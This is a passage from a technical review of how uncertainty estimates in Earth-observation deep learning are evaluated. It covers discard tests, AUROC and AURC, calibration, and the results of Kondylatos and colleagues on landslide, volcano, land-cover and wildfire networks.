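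Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues come closer still to a circular test. Their uncertainty score comes from a small module trained to rank images by a classifier's loss, and their discard test then measures loss. The test uses datasets and classifiers that were not used to train the module, so if loss falls as the most uncertain images are discarded, that is evidence that the score carries over to new tasks. But it shows only that the score predicts loss, which depends on more than whether the classifier is wrong.

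Error rates are a poor guide when one class is rare, as in the Taiwanese landslide maps. According to *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024), they often fail for pixel-level tasks too. A common replacement is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "landslide" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of landslides found). However, discarding uncertain predictions changes the mix of classes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hillsides have slid, and a network finds 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Its error rate is 4% and its F1 score is 0.80. After the most uncertain half is discarded, only two landslides remain, and the network finds one of them with no false alarms. The error rate falls to 0.2%, but the F1 score also falls, to 0.67. Neither figure shows that 98 of the 100 landslides were discarded. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep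 Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* addresses this by plotting, beside each curve, the percentage of fires among the remaining predictions.

### Density plots and the classes behind them

A density plot shows the uncertainty scores as two smoothed histograms, one for correct predictions and one for wrong ones, usually with a line at each median. If the score works, the wrong predictions lie further to the right and the two histograms barely overlap. Wrong predictions sometimes form two humps, one at high uncertainty and one near zero. If the median falls between the humps, almost none of the wrong predictions have scores near it.

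Each histogram has an area of 1 regardless of how many predictions it contains, so the plot looks the same whether 1% or 40% of the predictions are wrong. Readers therefore need the proportions, which Kondylatos and colleagues give in the legend.

They also plot each class separately, because a combined plot can mislead. Suppose 900 pixels of a map are intact slope and 100 are landslide. A network gives every intact pixel an uncertainty of 0.01 and every landslide pixel 0.2, and it gets 9 of the intact pixels and 50 of the landslide pixels wrong. In the combined plot, the median uncertainty is 0.2 for wrong predictions and 0.01 for correct ones, a twentyfold difference. Within each class, wrong and correct predictions have the same uncertainty. The score is useful for identifying the difficult class, but it can't help a reviewer decide which landslide pixels to check.

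The per-class plots group predictions by true label, which a user does not know. A user who sees a pixel classified as "intact" wants to know whether it is a missed landslide. Judging this requires comparing the wrong predictions in the landslide plot with the correct predictions in the intact plot, but those two histograms are never drawn together.

### AUROC and AUPRC

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct predictions flagged as the uncertainty threshold changes. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as half. Hendrycks and Gimpel's percentages for softmax probabilities were AUROCs, as was the 56% above.

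Pairing each of the three errors with each of the seven correct predictions among the ten hillsides gives 21 pairs. The errors at ranks 1 and 2 are more uncertain than all seven correct predictions, and the error at rank 5 is more uncertain than five of them. The error is therefore the more uncertain prediction in 19 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 19/21, or 0.90.

With so few errors, moving one of them can change the AUROC a lot. If the error at rank 5 moved to rank 10, the AUROC would fall to 14/21, or 0.67. Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues suspect that too few failures are the reason when one of their own measures, a generalisation of the AUROC, comes out worse than chance. The pooling problem also affects the AUROC. The map with 900 intact pixels and 100 landslide pixels has an AUROC of 0.90 overall but exactly 0.5 within each class.

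The AUROC does not depend on how many errors there are, so a high value can be misleading. If a network made ten predictions and the five most uncertain were its only errors, its AUROC would be a perfect 1 although half its predictions were wrong. A high AUROC can also accompany many false flags. Suppose 1% of a million pixels are wrong, and a threshold flags 80% of the wrong pixels and 10% of the correct ones. The AUROC could be around 0.9, but reviewers would receive 8,000 errors and 99,000 correct pixels, or about one error in every 13 flags.

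The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on the number of errors, because precision here is the share of selected predictions that belong to the class of interest. That class can be either the errors or the correct predictions. For the ten hillsides, the same ranking gives an AUPRC of 0.87 for finding errors and 0.96 for finding correct predictions. A random ranking would give about 0.30 for errors and 0.70 for correct predictions, which are the shares of the two classes.

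An AUPRC has to be compared with the value a random score would reach. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, the network that predicts only data uncertainty has an AUPRC of 0.889 for identifying correct predictions. Its precision and recall imply that about 85% of its predictions are correct, so a random score would reach about 0.85. The network's AUROC is 0.658. Segmentation studies also compute precision and recall for errors pixel by pixel.

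### Risk and coverage

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the predictions that users keep, called the selective risk, against coverage. It shows the same information as a discard test of the error rate, read from the other end. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) took the curve from earlier work and applied it to deep networks. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, counting this time from the least uncertain. The selective risk after keeping $k$ of $n$ predictions and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) are

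$$R_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i,\qquad \mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}R_k$$

The ten hillside predictions have an AURC of 0.096, where lower is better. A perfect ranking of the same predictions, with all three errors at the uncertain end, would have an AURC of 0.065, and a random ranking would average 0.30. The lowest possible AURC depends on the network's accuracy, so the AURC reflects both how often the network is wrong and how well the score finds the errors. Some studies subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, here 0.031, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) report in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the excess still varies with accuracy.

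Their main complaint concerns confident errors. An error on the prediction with the lowest uncertainty is in the kept set at every coverage, and at low coverage it is one of only a few predictions there. *UtilityBench* (2026) gives the resulting weight of an error at position $j$ as

$$\alpha_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

Among ten predictions, an error on the most certain one adds 0.29 to the AURC and an error on the least certain one adds 0.01. For large test sets, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an error's weight as minus the natural logarithm of the share of predictions that are more certain. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one with only 1% of predictions above it has a weight of 4.6.

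All the tests in this section assume that the labels are correct, but the AURC is especially sensitive to wrong ones. Traub and colleagues compared two uncertainty scores on a set of small photographs. One had both the more accurate network and the better ranking, but the other had the better AURC because of a handful of confident errors out of 446. The photographs behind the most confident errors turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. EO datasets contain many such cases. For example, if a network confidently and correctly detects a landslide just outside a misplaced outline, the detection counts as a confident error, which the AURC penalises more than any other kind.

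Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of errors kept by all $n$ predictions instead of by the $k$ kept. This "generalized risk" is the chance that any incoming prediction is both wrong and accepted. The area under its curve, the AUGRC, has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. For the hillsides it is 0.065, which means that, averaged over all thresholds, 6.5% of predictions are errors that pass as certain. A perfect ranking would give 0.045 and a random one 0.15. The area improves whenever accuracy or the AUROC improves while the other stays fixed, which is not true of the AURC. An error at the very top of a long ranking counts twice as much as one in the middle, instead of many times as much. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 uncertainty scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the best three changed on five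 of six datasets, so the choice of measure can decide which method a study recommends.

AURC values from different papers are seldom comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) normalises the area in a way that gives slightly larger values than the usual method. It also notes that pooling predictions from several trained networks can give a noticeably different area from averaging the networks' separate areas. If many pixels have exactly the same uncertainty, the result also depends on the order in which the program reads them. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each tie.

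The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) also includes thresholds that nobody would choose. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random, but agencies don't choose coverage this way. An agency with enough staff to review 5% of a map needs the error at 95% coverage, and the AURC could be excellent because of low error at 20% coverage. Reporting results at a few fixed coverages helps, as *ShiftGuard* does at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) instead fixes a tolerable error rate and reports how much coverage is left.

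None of these areas accounts for how much harm an error does. *UtilityBench*, which deals with language models, proves that two systems with errors at the same positions have the same AURC even if one system's errors do far more damage. Suppose one of the three errors on the hillsides is a missed landslide and the other two are false alarms. A reviewer with time to check two predictions will see the missed landslide first if it is at rank 1, but will leave it unchecked and treated as certain if it is at rank 5. The AUROC, MF, DI, AURC and error rate after two discards are the same in both cases.

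Most test sets contain only images like those in training. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends the AURC to test sets that also contain unfamiliar inputs, and allows thresholds on two scores instead of one. The extended measure uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so it gives an optimistic bound on what a user could achieve.

### Calibration is a separate test

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on calibration. It sorts predictions into $M$ bins by the probability of the predicted class, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of correct predictions there:

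$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average probability. Suppose a network gives all ten hillsides a probability of 0.7 and seven are correct. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every prediction has the same score. Another network gives the seven correct predictions 0.99 and the three wrong ones 0.97. Its AUROC is 1, so a threshold of 0.98 would separate them, but its ECE is 0.28 because its average probability is 0.98 and its accuracy is only 0.7.

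The ECE can miss errors because those in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If a flood network gives a probability of 0.8 to equal numbers of predictions in open fields, where it is always right, and in towns, where it is right 60% of the time, its average accuracy is 80% and the bin shows no gap. The ECE can also hide poor performance on rare events, as Farajpoor and Narimani warned. If 98% of pixels are plainly intact and the network's probabilities for them are off by 0.001, while those for the remaining 2% are off by 0.3, the ECE is only 0.007.

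It also evaluates the mean probability, so it does not directly test a learned variance. For predicted quantities, the closest equivalent is a spread-skill diagram, which groups predictions by their predicted standard deviation and compares that value with the actual error in each group.

Authors sometimes confuse calibration with ranking. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* takes the falling discard curves of its models as a sign that their uncertainty is "well-calibrated". Discard curves can't show calibration, because multiplying every uncertainty by ten would leave the order, and hence the curve, unchanged.

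### Manufacturing a true uncertainty

Another approach is to create data whose correct uncertainty is known in advance. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) built three such EO datasets for *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?*, focusing on data uncertainty. For two of them, they made many copies of clean inputs with simulated noise added, ran the copies through a reference model that they treated as the truth, and measured how much the outputs varied. Methods are then tested on how well they predict that variation.

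One dataset concerns the biomass of single trees. The reference model is an equation that foresters use for tropical trees:

$$B=0.0673\,(\rho D^2 H)^{0.976}$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the trunk, $H$ the height of the tree and $\rho$ the density of its wood. The equation is only an approximation for real trees, but in the simulation it is true by definition. Wang and colleagues drew realistic diameters and heights, then added random measurement errors in proportion to the size of each tree. A network trained on such data meets a mixture, since a trunk recorded as 50 cm may really measure 45 cm or 55 cm. They therefore estimated the reference uncertainty from the pooled noisy data, using 800 neighbouring simulated points for each value.

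They tested a small network with the Gaussian output described earlier, training it separately at each noise level. The figures are root-mean-square errors relative to the true values:

| Measurement noise | Error in biomass | Error in predicted data uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 999% |
| 5% | 8% | 134% |
| 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 15% | 24% | 63% |
| 20% | 29% | 96% |

The uncertainty estimates are worst where the biomass estimates are good. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss function and partly to a mixing of aleatoric (data) and epistemic (model) uncertainty. At 1% noise, there is hardly any data noise to learn, so most of the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect fit. The Gaussian loss fits $\sigma$ to that error too, so model uncertainty is labelled as data uncertainty. At 10% noise, enlarging the training set reduced the error in predicted uncertainty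 from 23% to 21%. The true data uncertainty had not changed, so some of the original error must have come from what the network had not yet learned. A second method, which also receives the noise level as an input, had similar problems.

The predicted uncertainty rose and fell with the reference, with a correlation above 0.95 across the five noise levels for 90% of the test points. But each noise level had its own network, so this shows that networks trained on noisier data predict more uncertainty, not that any one network would assign the highest uncertainty to its worst predictions.

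The second dataset is for outlining buildings. Wang and colleagues rendered 10,000 aerial image patches from a 3D model of Berlin, then made noisy versions with two kinds of sensor noise and with errors in the camera angle, about 6 million images in all. No equation turns an image into a building outline, so the reference model had to be a neural network, trained on a large number of clean images. The researchers fed it 50 noisy versions of each patch and calculated the reference uncertainty from the spread of its logits.

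Wang and colleagues assume that their reference network has very little model uncertainty because it was trained on so much clean data. But it was not trained on noisy images, so the scatter in its outputs may reflect its own weakness on unfamiliar images as well as the noise. They acknowledge that an inaccurate reference model mixes model uncertainty with uncertainty from the noise, and that a perfect one may be impossible for segmentation. The two methods they tested followed the reference closely as noise increased but usually overestimated it. At the highest level of one type of sensor noise, for example, the reference was 1.64 and the methods gave 2.28 and 2.68. Each patch has only one reference value, an average over its pixels, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a method flags the right pixels.

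The third dataset sorts patches of ten European cities into 17 types of built and natural land. Instead of simulated noise, Wang and colleagues used the split of ten independent votes by remote sensing experts on each labelled area as the reference for uncertainty. A split of six votes to four, for example, shows uncertainty that a single label would hide. Training on the vote shares instead of the majority label cut the ECE from 9.8% to 5.8% and hardly changed accuracy. The dataset is small because ten expert votes per area are expensive.

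## Results on land cover, landslides, volcanoes and wildfires

Kondylatos and colleagues trained networks on four Earth observation tasks to predict the data uncertainty in their own outputs, then checked these estimates with discard tests and density plots. They chose each dataset for its known label noise, so the comparison favours a method built to model such noise and includes no task with clean labels.

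### The four datasets

For land cover, Kondylatos and colleagues used BigEarthNet, which has 590,326 Sentinel-2 patches cut from 125 larger scenes, according to *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022). Each patch covers 1.2 km by 1.2 km. The network is a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers. It makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each land-cover class, so one patch can be both "pastures" and "broad-leaved forest". They kept the dataset's own training, validation and test split. The main source of noise is the uneven quality of the national land-cover maps used to make the labels.

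The landslide data come from the 2018 Hokkaido earthquake. Boehm, Leong and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning for Rapid Landslide Detection using Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Datacubes*, divided the area into squares of 128 by 128 pixels (1.28 km on a side) and kept only the 277 that contain at least one landslide pixel. About 9% of the pixels are landslide. The network of Kondylatos and colleagues takes radar images in two polarisations (orientations of the radar wave). Its input combines an average of several passes from before the earthquake with a single pass from after it, the only later pass a rescue team would have in the first days. Kondylatos and colleagues trained on 70% of the data, tuned the temperature on 20% and tested on 10%, which is about 28 squares if they started from the same 277. The noise in this dataset is the poor fit between the experts' outlines and the radar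 images.

The volcano dataset, Hephaestus, has 19,919 InSAR images of 44 volcanoes from 2014 to 2021, and 1,833 of them show ground deformation (Bountos, Papoutsis and colleagues (2022), in *Hephaestus*). The network classifies each whole image by whether the ground has moved. Kondylatos and colleagues held back 12 locations for testing, with 547 deformation images and 6,990 others, a mix meant to resemble what an early warning system would receive. A known difficulty is that the atmosphere produces fringes like those of moving ground. Bountos and colleagues also report that their annotators used the literature on each volcano's past activity and the order of the images in time, neither of which the network has. This matters for uncertainty because two images that look alike can therefore have different labels for reasons that no network working from a single image could learn.

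The wildfire network forecasts next-day danger for one-kilometre squares in and around Greece, using ten days of weather and vegetation data, plus terrain and signs of human activity. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time. It was trained on data from 2009 to 2018, tuned on 2019 and tested on 2020. The 3,684 test examples consist of 1,228 high-danger squares, which burned in fires of more than 30 hectares, and twice as many low-danger ones. The labels are noisy because some hillsides labelled low-danger were ready to burn but no fire started there.

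### Accuracy against the ordinary network

Before looking at the flags, Kondylatos and colleagues checked whether learning the noise reduces accuracy. They compared three versions of each network: an ordinary one and two with learned noise, one at a temperature of 1 and the other at the temperature that did best on the validation data. The AUPRC in this table measures how well the network detects the class of interest, such as landslides, not how well uncertainty identifies errors.

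| Task and network | F1, ordinary | F1, temperature 1 | F1, tuned | AUPRC, ordinary | AUPRC, temperature 1 | AUPRC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover, ResNet-50 | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Landslides, U-Net++ | 0.545 | 0.476 | 0.593 | 0.660 | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Volcanoes, ResNet-18 | 0.402 | 0.315 | 0.387 | 0.357 | 0.261 | 0.304 |
| Volcanoes, ResNet-50 | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.518 | 0.437 | 0.435 | 0.518 |
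| Volcanoes, DenseNet121 | 0.339 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.359 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Wildfire danger, LSTM | 0.767 | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.883 |

For land cover and wildfire danger, learned noise helps a little on both measures.

On landslides, F1 rises from 0.545 to 0.593, but the AUPRC falls from 0.660 to 0.640. Kondylatos and colleagues suggest that averaging many noisy draws makes the network less confident at ambiguous places such as landslide edges, so it finds fewer true landslide pixels with high confidence. This would lower the AUPRC, which covers all thresholds, but not necessarily F1, which uses one fixed threshold. Another possible explanation is that the probabilities shifted so that the fixed threshold divides the ranked pixels at a better place. That would raise F1 even though the ranking, which alone determines the AUPRC, got slightly worse. The version with a temperature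 of 1 fits this explanation, because its F1 is 0.117 lower than the tuned version's while its AUPRC is almost the same. If this explanation is right, moving the ordinary network's threshold might have improved F1 as much as learning the noise did.

The volcano results include the largest gains and the only loss on both measures. F1 rises from 0.436 to 0.518 with ResNet-50 and from 0.339 to 0.495 with DenseNet121. With ResNet-18, the smallest of the three networks, F1 falls from 0.402 to 0.387 and AUPRC from 0.357 to 0.304. Kondylatos and colleagues attribute the gains in the two larger networks to the method's ability to capture uncertainty in the labels.

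The ResNet-50 results are a reason for caution. The learned-noise network's F1 was 0.428 at a temperature of 1 and 0.09 higher at its best temperature, 0.9. That difference is larger than the whole gain over the ordinary network, even though such a small change in temperature hardly alters the model. The most likely explanation is that F1 varies a lot between training runs of the same network on this task, but the study gives one figure for each model and no spread across runs. The search over nineteen temperatures also gave the learned-noise network nineteen chances of a good run. The ordinary network presumably had fewer, since it has no temperature to search over.

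Even the best volcano network is weak, with an F1 of 0.518. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have found 283 of the 547 deformation images, missed 264 and raised about as many false alarms. That is roughly 530 errors, compared with 547 for a network that always predicted "no deformation". Bountos and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.82 for a ResNet-18 on the same dataset, but they had cropped the deformation images to the area with the fringes. A warning system has to work on the whole image, because nobody knows beforehand where to crop.

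### Discarding the uncertain predictions

The discard test used ten discard fractions, so each curve has nine steps. The loss fell at every step for land cover and wildfire danger, giving a monotonicity fraction (MF) of 1. It fell at seven of the nine steps for landslides (0.78) and at four for volcanoes (0.44). Kondylatos and colleagues describe the behaviour across all four tasks as optimal, but the volcano result contradicts this.

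The volcano curve falls at first, rises slightly once half of the images have been removed, and falls again at the end. Kondylatos and colleagues describe the rise as closer to a plateau and attribute it to class imbalance. Most of the test images show no deformation, and the network classifies them with low loss and low uncertainty, so little loss remains after the first few steps.

Imbalance explains why the curve flattens, but it can't by itself raise the loss. The average rises only if the remaining images have a higher average loss than those just discarded, so some badly wrong predictions must have low uncertainty. Suppose ten missed deformations, each with a loss of 4.6, are among the 3,768 images left at the halfway point. They add 0.012 to the average loss. If all ten remain when only a fifth of the images are left, they add 0.031, which is enough to bend the curve upwards when nearly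 all the other images are easy.

For an observatory, this is less serious than an MF of 0.44 suggests, because the loss falls when a team sets aside the most uncertain tenth or fifth of its images for review. But the team can't assume that its predictions for the most certain images are correct.

The perfect score for wildfires may not hold elsewhere either. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, which covers the whole Mediterranean, the loss of a network that modeled only data uncertainty rose slightly at the later discard fractions.

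### Missed fires look certain

In the density plots, wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than correct ones in all four tasks when all classes are pooled. This pattern is less consistent when the plots are split by true label.

For land cover, wrong predictions still have higher uncertainty than correct ones within every class. For landslides, intact pixels have almost no uncertainty when the network classifies them correctly and more when it doesn't. Uncertainty varies widely among landslide pixels, both detected and missed, but tends to be higher for the missed ones. In the volcano images, uncertainty clearly separates missed deformation from detected deformation. Images without deformation generally have lower uncertainty, even the few that the network misclassifies.

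These results are encouraging for someone checking a landslide or volcano map, because missed landslides and missed deformation should tend to have higher predicted uncertainty than places correctly marked "intact" or "no deformation".

The wildfire results are different. Among squares labelled "low danger", the wrong predictions are false alarms, and the network gives them clearly higher uncertainty than the correct ones. Among squares labelled "high danger", the wrong predictions are missed fires, and their uncertainty is about as low as for the fires the network predicted. Flagging uncertain predictions would therefore catch many false alarms but leave most missed fires marked as certain. If the network's precision and recall both equalled its F1 of 0.776, it would have missed about 275 of the 1,228 squares that burned.

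Kondylatos and colleagues attribute the low uncertainty to the labels. A "high danger" label records an actual fire, so it contains little noise, and they think the characteristics of the data kept the network from predicting high uncertainty even when it was wrong. This reasoning can be extended to fires on cool, damp days. If nearly all such days in the training data are labeled "low danger", the network learns that their labels contain almost no noise. When a fire does break out on such a day, the forecast is therefore wrong and the uncertainty is low.

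The higher uncertainty of false alarms may partly reflect the season. The uncertainties of both correct and wrong "low danger" predictions form two humps, one near zero and one much higher, which Kondylatos and colleagues relate to the noisier labels of summer. False alarms presumably also happen mostly in summer. A score that only rose in summer would therefore give false alarms higher uncertainty than correct predictions, but it wouldn't help someone choose between two hillsides in August.

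Some of these false alarms are probably correct warnings about hillsides where no spark fell, yet flagging them as uncertain counts as a success. The same can happen where a land cover label is wrong or a landslide outline is misplaced. *reBEN* (Clasen, Hackel and colleagues, 2024), a corrected version of BigEarthNet, shows a patch of sea originally labelled "urban fabric" and a patch of pasture whose label leaves out its buildings. In each case, a reviewer who follows the flag finds a correct prediction and a bad label. Such flags are more useful for cleaning a dataset than for checking a map. In the wildfire task, the flags do well on errors that may come from bad labels and badly on fires that really happened.

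### What certain and uncertain images look like

Kondylatos and colleagues also looked at individual examples, including eight volcano images. A person would find the low-uncertainty images easy, because deformation appears as distinct fringes and the images without deformation are smooth apart from small disturbances, probably from the atmosphere.

The high-uncertainty images are harder for different reasons. One image without deformation has a prominent fringe that probably misled the network. In one deformation image, the pattern is faint. In another, the InSAR image was badly overlaid on the terrain model, which distorted it. Kondylatos and colleagues could not explain the high uncertainty of the remaining image.

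The distorted image illustrates a quirk of the Hephaestus dataset, which stores its InSAR data as coloured pictures. The pictures use several colour scales, and some have the strength of the radar echo laid over the phase. Kondylatos and colleagues note that such choices can change the prediction. Some of the "data uncertainty" on this task therefore comes from how the pictures were drawn, and working from the original phase values might remove it.

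Hephaestus's annotators rated their confidence in each deformation label from 0 to 1. Bountos and colleagues explain that low confidence means the image is hard for an expert to interpret. Comparing these ratings with the predicted variance would also be a more direct check, since it would show whether the network is uncertain about the same images as the experts. Kondylatos and colleagues do not make this comparison.

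On the landslide maps, uncertainty is highest along the edges of the slides, where the outlines are least reliable. This pattern is expected if the method has learned the label noise, but it is weak evidence of that, because segmentation networks commonly give high uncertainty at boundaries, where a single pixel may be half debris and half slope. The maps might look much the same if the outlines were carefully aligned.

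The land-cover patches with the highest average uncertainty contain several kinds of land that are hard to tell apart by eye. Among individual classes, inland wetlands have the highest uncertainty. Kondylatos and colleagues show three patches where the network's wetland prediction was very uncertain, only one of which is labelled as containing wetlands. Wetlands reflect light much as vegetation, forest or bare soil does, so the difficulty comes from the images as much as from the labels.

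### Was the learned variance needed?

Kondylatos and colleagues leave untested the suggestion that softmax probabilities might stand in for data uncertainty on the wildfire maps. If it is right, it also explains the missed fires. At this task's low temperature, the mean probability largely determines the variance, so a missed fire with a variance near zero must have had a forecast probability near zero. One minus the highest probability would also be low for that square, so this simpler score would not recover these fires either, and the learned variance has no advantage over it there.

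The comparison is also unresolved for the other three tasks, because the discard tests and density plots cover only the learned variance and not the ordinary network's own probabilities. The landslide network has a temperature of 2 and one of the volcano networks a temperature of 5, so their variances could differ more from the simple score than the wildfire network's does, which might help or hurt. The study supports the claim that learned variance is related to error on these tasks, but it doesn't test whether the variance is better than a score that any classifier already provides.

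### Neighbouring patches, one earthquake and one fire season

Kondylatos and colleagues conclude that the predicted uncertainties are reliable. Their tests support this mainly for data similar to the training data, because most of the test data are not very different from it.

The land-cover test is the least demanding. Clasen and colleagues found that the split supplied with BigEarthNet places training and test patches close together. Where two satellite scenes overlap, patches of the same ground can end up in different sets. They say this makes reliable evaluation difficult, and their corrected version of the dataset uses a split that keeps the sets apart. An MF of 1 on the old split may partly reflect how similar the test patches were to the training patches.

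The landslide test covers one earthquake in one region. Every square in the dataset contains a landslide, but most of the ground on a real emergency map does not. The study therefore doesn't show how often the network would be wrong, or falsely certain, over long stretches of intact slope. Boehm and colleagues list regions with other terrain, vegetation and geology as future work.

The wildfire test uses a later year than the training data, which makes it a fair test of forecasting, but that year, 2020, had a typical fire season. In 2021 Greece had extreme fires, with temperatures and humidity outside the range of the training years. An earlier LSTM built on the same data was more accurate in 2021 than in 2020, but Kondylatos and colleagues tested only on 2020, so it is unknown whether the uncertainty estimates would also have remained reliable. The test also doesn't measure how well the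 model picks out dangerous squares on a day when others are already burning, as a forecaster in August has to do, because all the "low danger" examples come from days without fires.

Only the volcano test uses locations the network has not seen and roughly the real proportion of quiet images. It also has the lowest F1 and the lowest MF. The cause could be the new locations, the imbalance that Kondylatos and colleagues blame, or InSAR images being harder to read. A volcano test with familiar locations and the same imbalance would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

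The discard curves show the loss, not the error rate. Kondylatos and colleagues do not report what share of the errors lies above any given uncertainty threshold, or how many correct predictions a reviewer would have to look at to find them, so an observatory could not work out its staffing from these results.

Kondylatos and colleagues say a key limitation of their work is that it estimates only aleatoric (data) uncertainty, and they plan to add epistemic uncertainty. This limitation matters most for unfamiliar images, where their tests are weakest. Kendall and Gal had found that aleatoric uncertainty is at best a weak sign that an image is unfamiliar, and test patches adjacent to the training patches are unlikely to expose this weakness. The Hokkaido network could produce a wrong map of slopes in Nepal with low uncertainty, and none of the four tests would have revealed this risk.

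## Wildfire danger: what is gained by adding model uncertainty

The wildfire network in the four-task study estimated only data uncertainty, and its uncertainty scores were about as low for the fires it missed as for the fires it predicted. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, also led by Kondylatos, adds model uncertainty to a similar network and compares the results with and without it.

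### Seventeen years of Mediterranean fires

The data come from Mesogeos, a data cube (a stack of maps on a shared grid) with daily values for every square kilometre of the Mediterranean from 2006 to 2022. It includes weather, soil moisture, vegetation, terrain, land cover, population and distance to roads, and it records 25,722 fires. The network, again an LSTM, takes the 45 days of conditions before the forecast date for one square and returns a probability of fire. The researchers trained it on data from 2006 to 2019, tuned it on 2020 and tested it on 2021 and 2022. The test includes the extreme Greek fire season of 2021, which the four-task study left out.

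The high-danger examples are the places where fires started. For each one, the researchers randomly drew two low-danger examples from places at least 62 km from any known ignition point, keeping the same mix of land cover as the fires. Fires therefore make up a third of the examples, although the whole cube has only about one fire for every two million cases without one.

### Dropout, ensembles and Bayes by Backpropagation

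A single network's predictions don't show what it has not learned. If several networks all fit the training data but disagree about a new hillside, the training data were not enough to determine the prediction there, and the size of the disagreement is used to estimate epistemic (model) uncertainty. The study obtained its networks in three ways.

Monte Carlo dropout needs the least computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, here half of those in some layers, which stops a network from relying too heavily on any one unit. All units are normally on when the network makes predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching random ones off and runs the network 50 times, so each run uses a slightly different network.

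A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The study used ten.

Bayes by Backpropagation replaces every weight, normally one number, with a normal distribution that has its own mean and standard deviation. Training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w|\theta)\,\|\,p(w)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q(w|\theta)}\big[\log p(y|x,w)\big]$$

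where $q(w|\theta)$ is the learned distribution of the weights and $p(w)$ is the prior, a distribution chosen before training. The left-hand term measures how far the learned distribution has moved from the prior, and the right-hand term is smaller when the weights fit the labels well. A weight that the data hardly constrain keeps a wide distribution, because narrowing it would not improve the fit. To make a forecast, the computer draws 50 complete sets of weights and runs the network with each. A network with distributions for weights is called a Bayesian neural network, and the study uses the name loosely for all three methods.

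### Sampling twice

The combined models add the learned logit noise to each of these networks. Network $i$ predicts its own mean logits and its own noise, and the computer draws the noise 1,000 times, which gives a probability $p_{i,s}$ for network $i$ and draw $s$. With $N$ networks and $S$ draws, let $\bar p_i$ be the average for one network and $\bar p$ the average of everything. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,s}(p_{i,s}-\bar p)^2}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\bar p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,s}(p_{i,s}-\bar p_i)^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

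Suppose one network gives a hillside fire probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 in two draws, and another gives 0.6 and 0.8. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.7, and the overall average is 0.5. The variance of all four numbers is 0.05, of which 0.04 is epistemic and 0.01 is aleatoric.

The two parts add up to the total because each draw's difference from $\bar p$ is its difference from its own network's average plus that average's difference from $\bar p$. When these differences are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel. This is true of any grid of numbers, so the identity is not evidence that either part measures what its name suggests.

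The "total" is also less than the full uncertainty about whether a fire will start. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a different variance split, which for a yes-or-no outcome $y$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]+\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

For the hillside, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. The wildfire study's total of 0.05 corresponds to $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, and the remaining 0.20 is the randomness that the individual probabilities already express. If every network and every draw gave exactly 0.5, the study's total would be zero, even though the forecast would be no better than a coin toss. In practice, the total probably leaves out little of the outcome's variance, because the temperature of 0.2 pushes most noisy draws towards 0 or 1. The total can never exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and about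 0.01 for a forecast of 0.01.

### The same number of errors, better flagged

The table gives the next-day results. The AUPRC here refers to finding fires, and the AUROC to finding wrong forecasts.

| Network | Learned noise | F1 | AUPRC | ECE | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.762 | 0.840 | 0.031 | not reported |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.770 | 0.846 | 0.022 | 0.658 |
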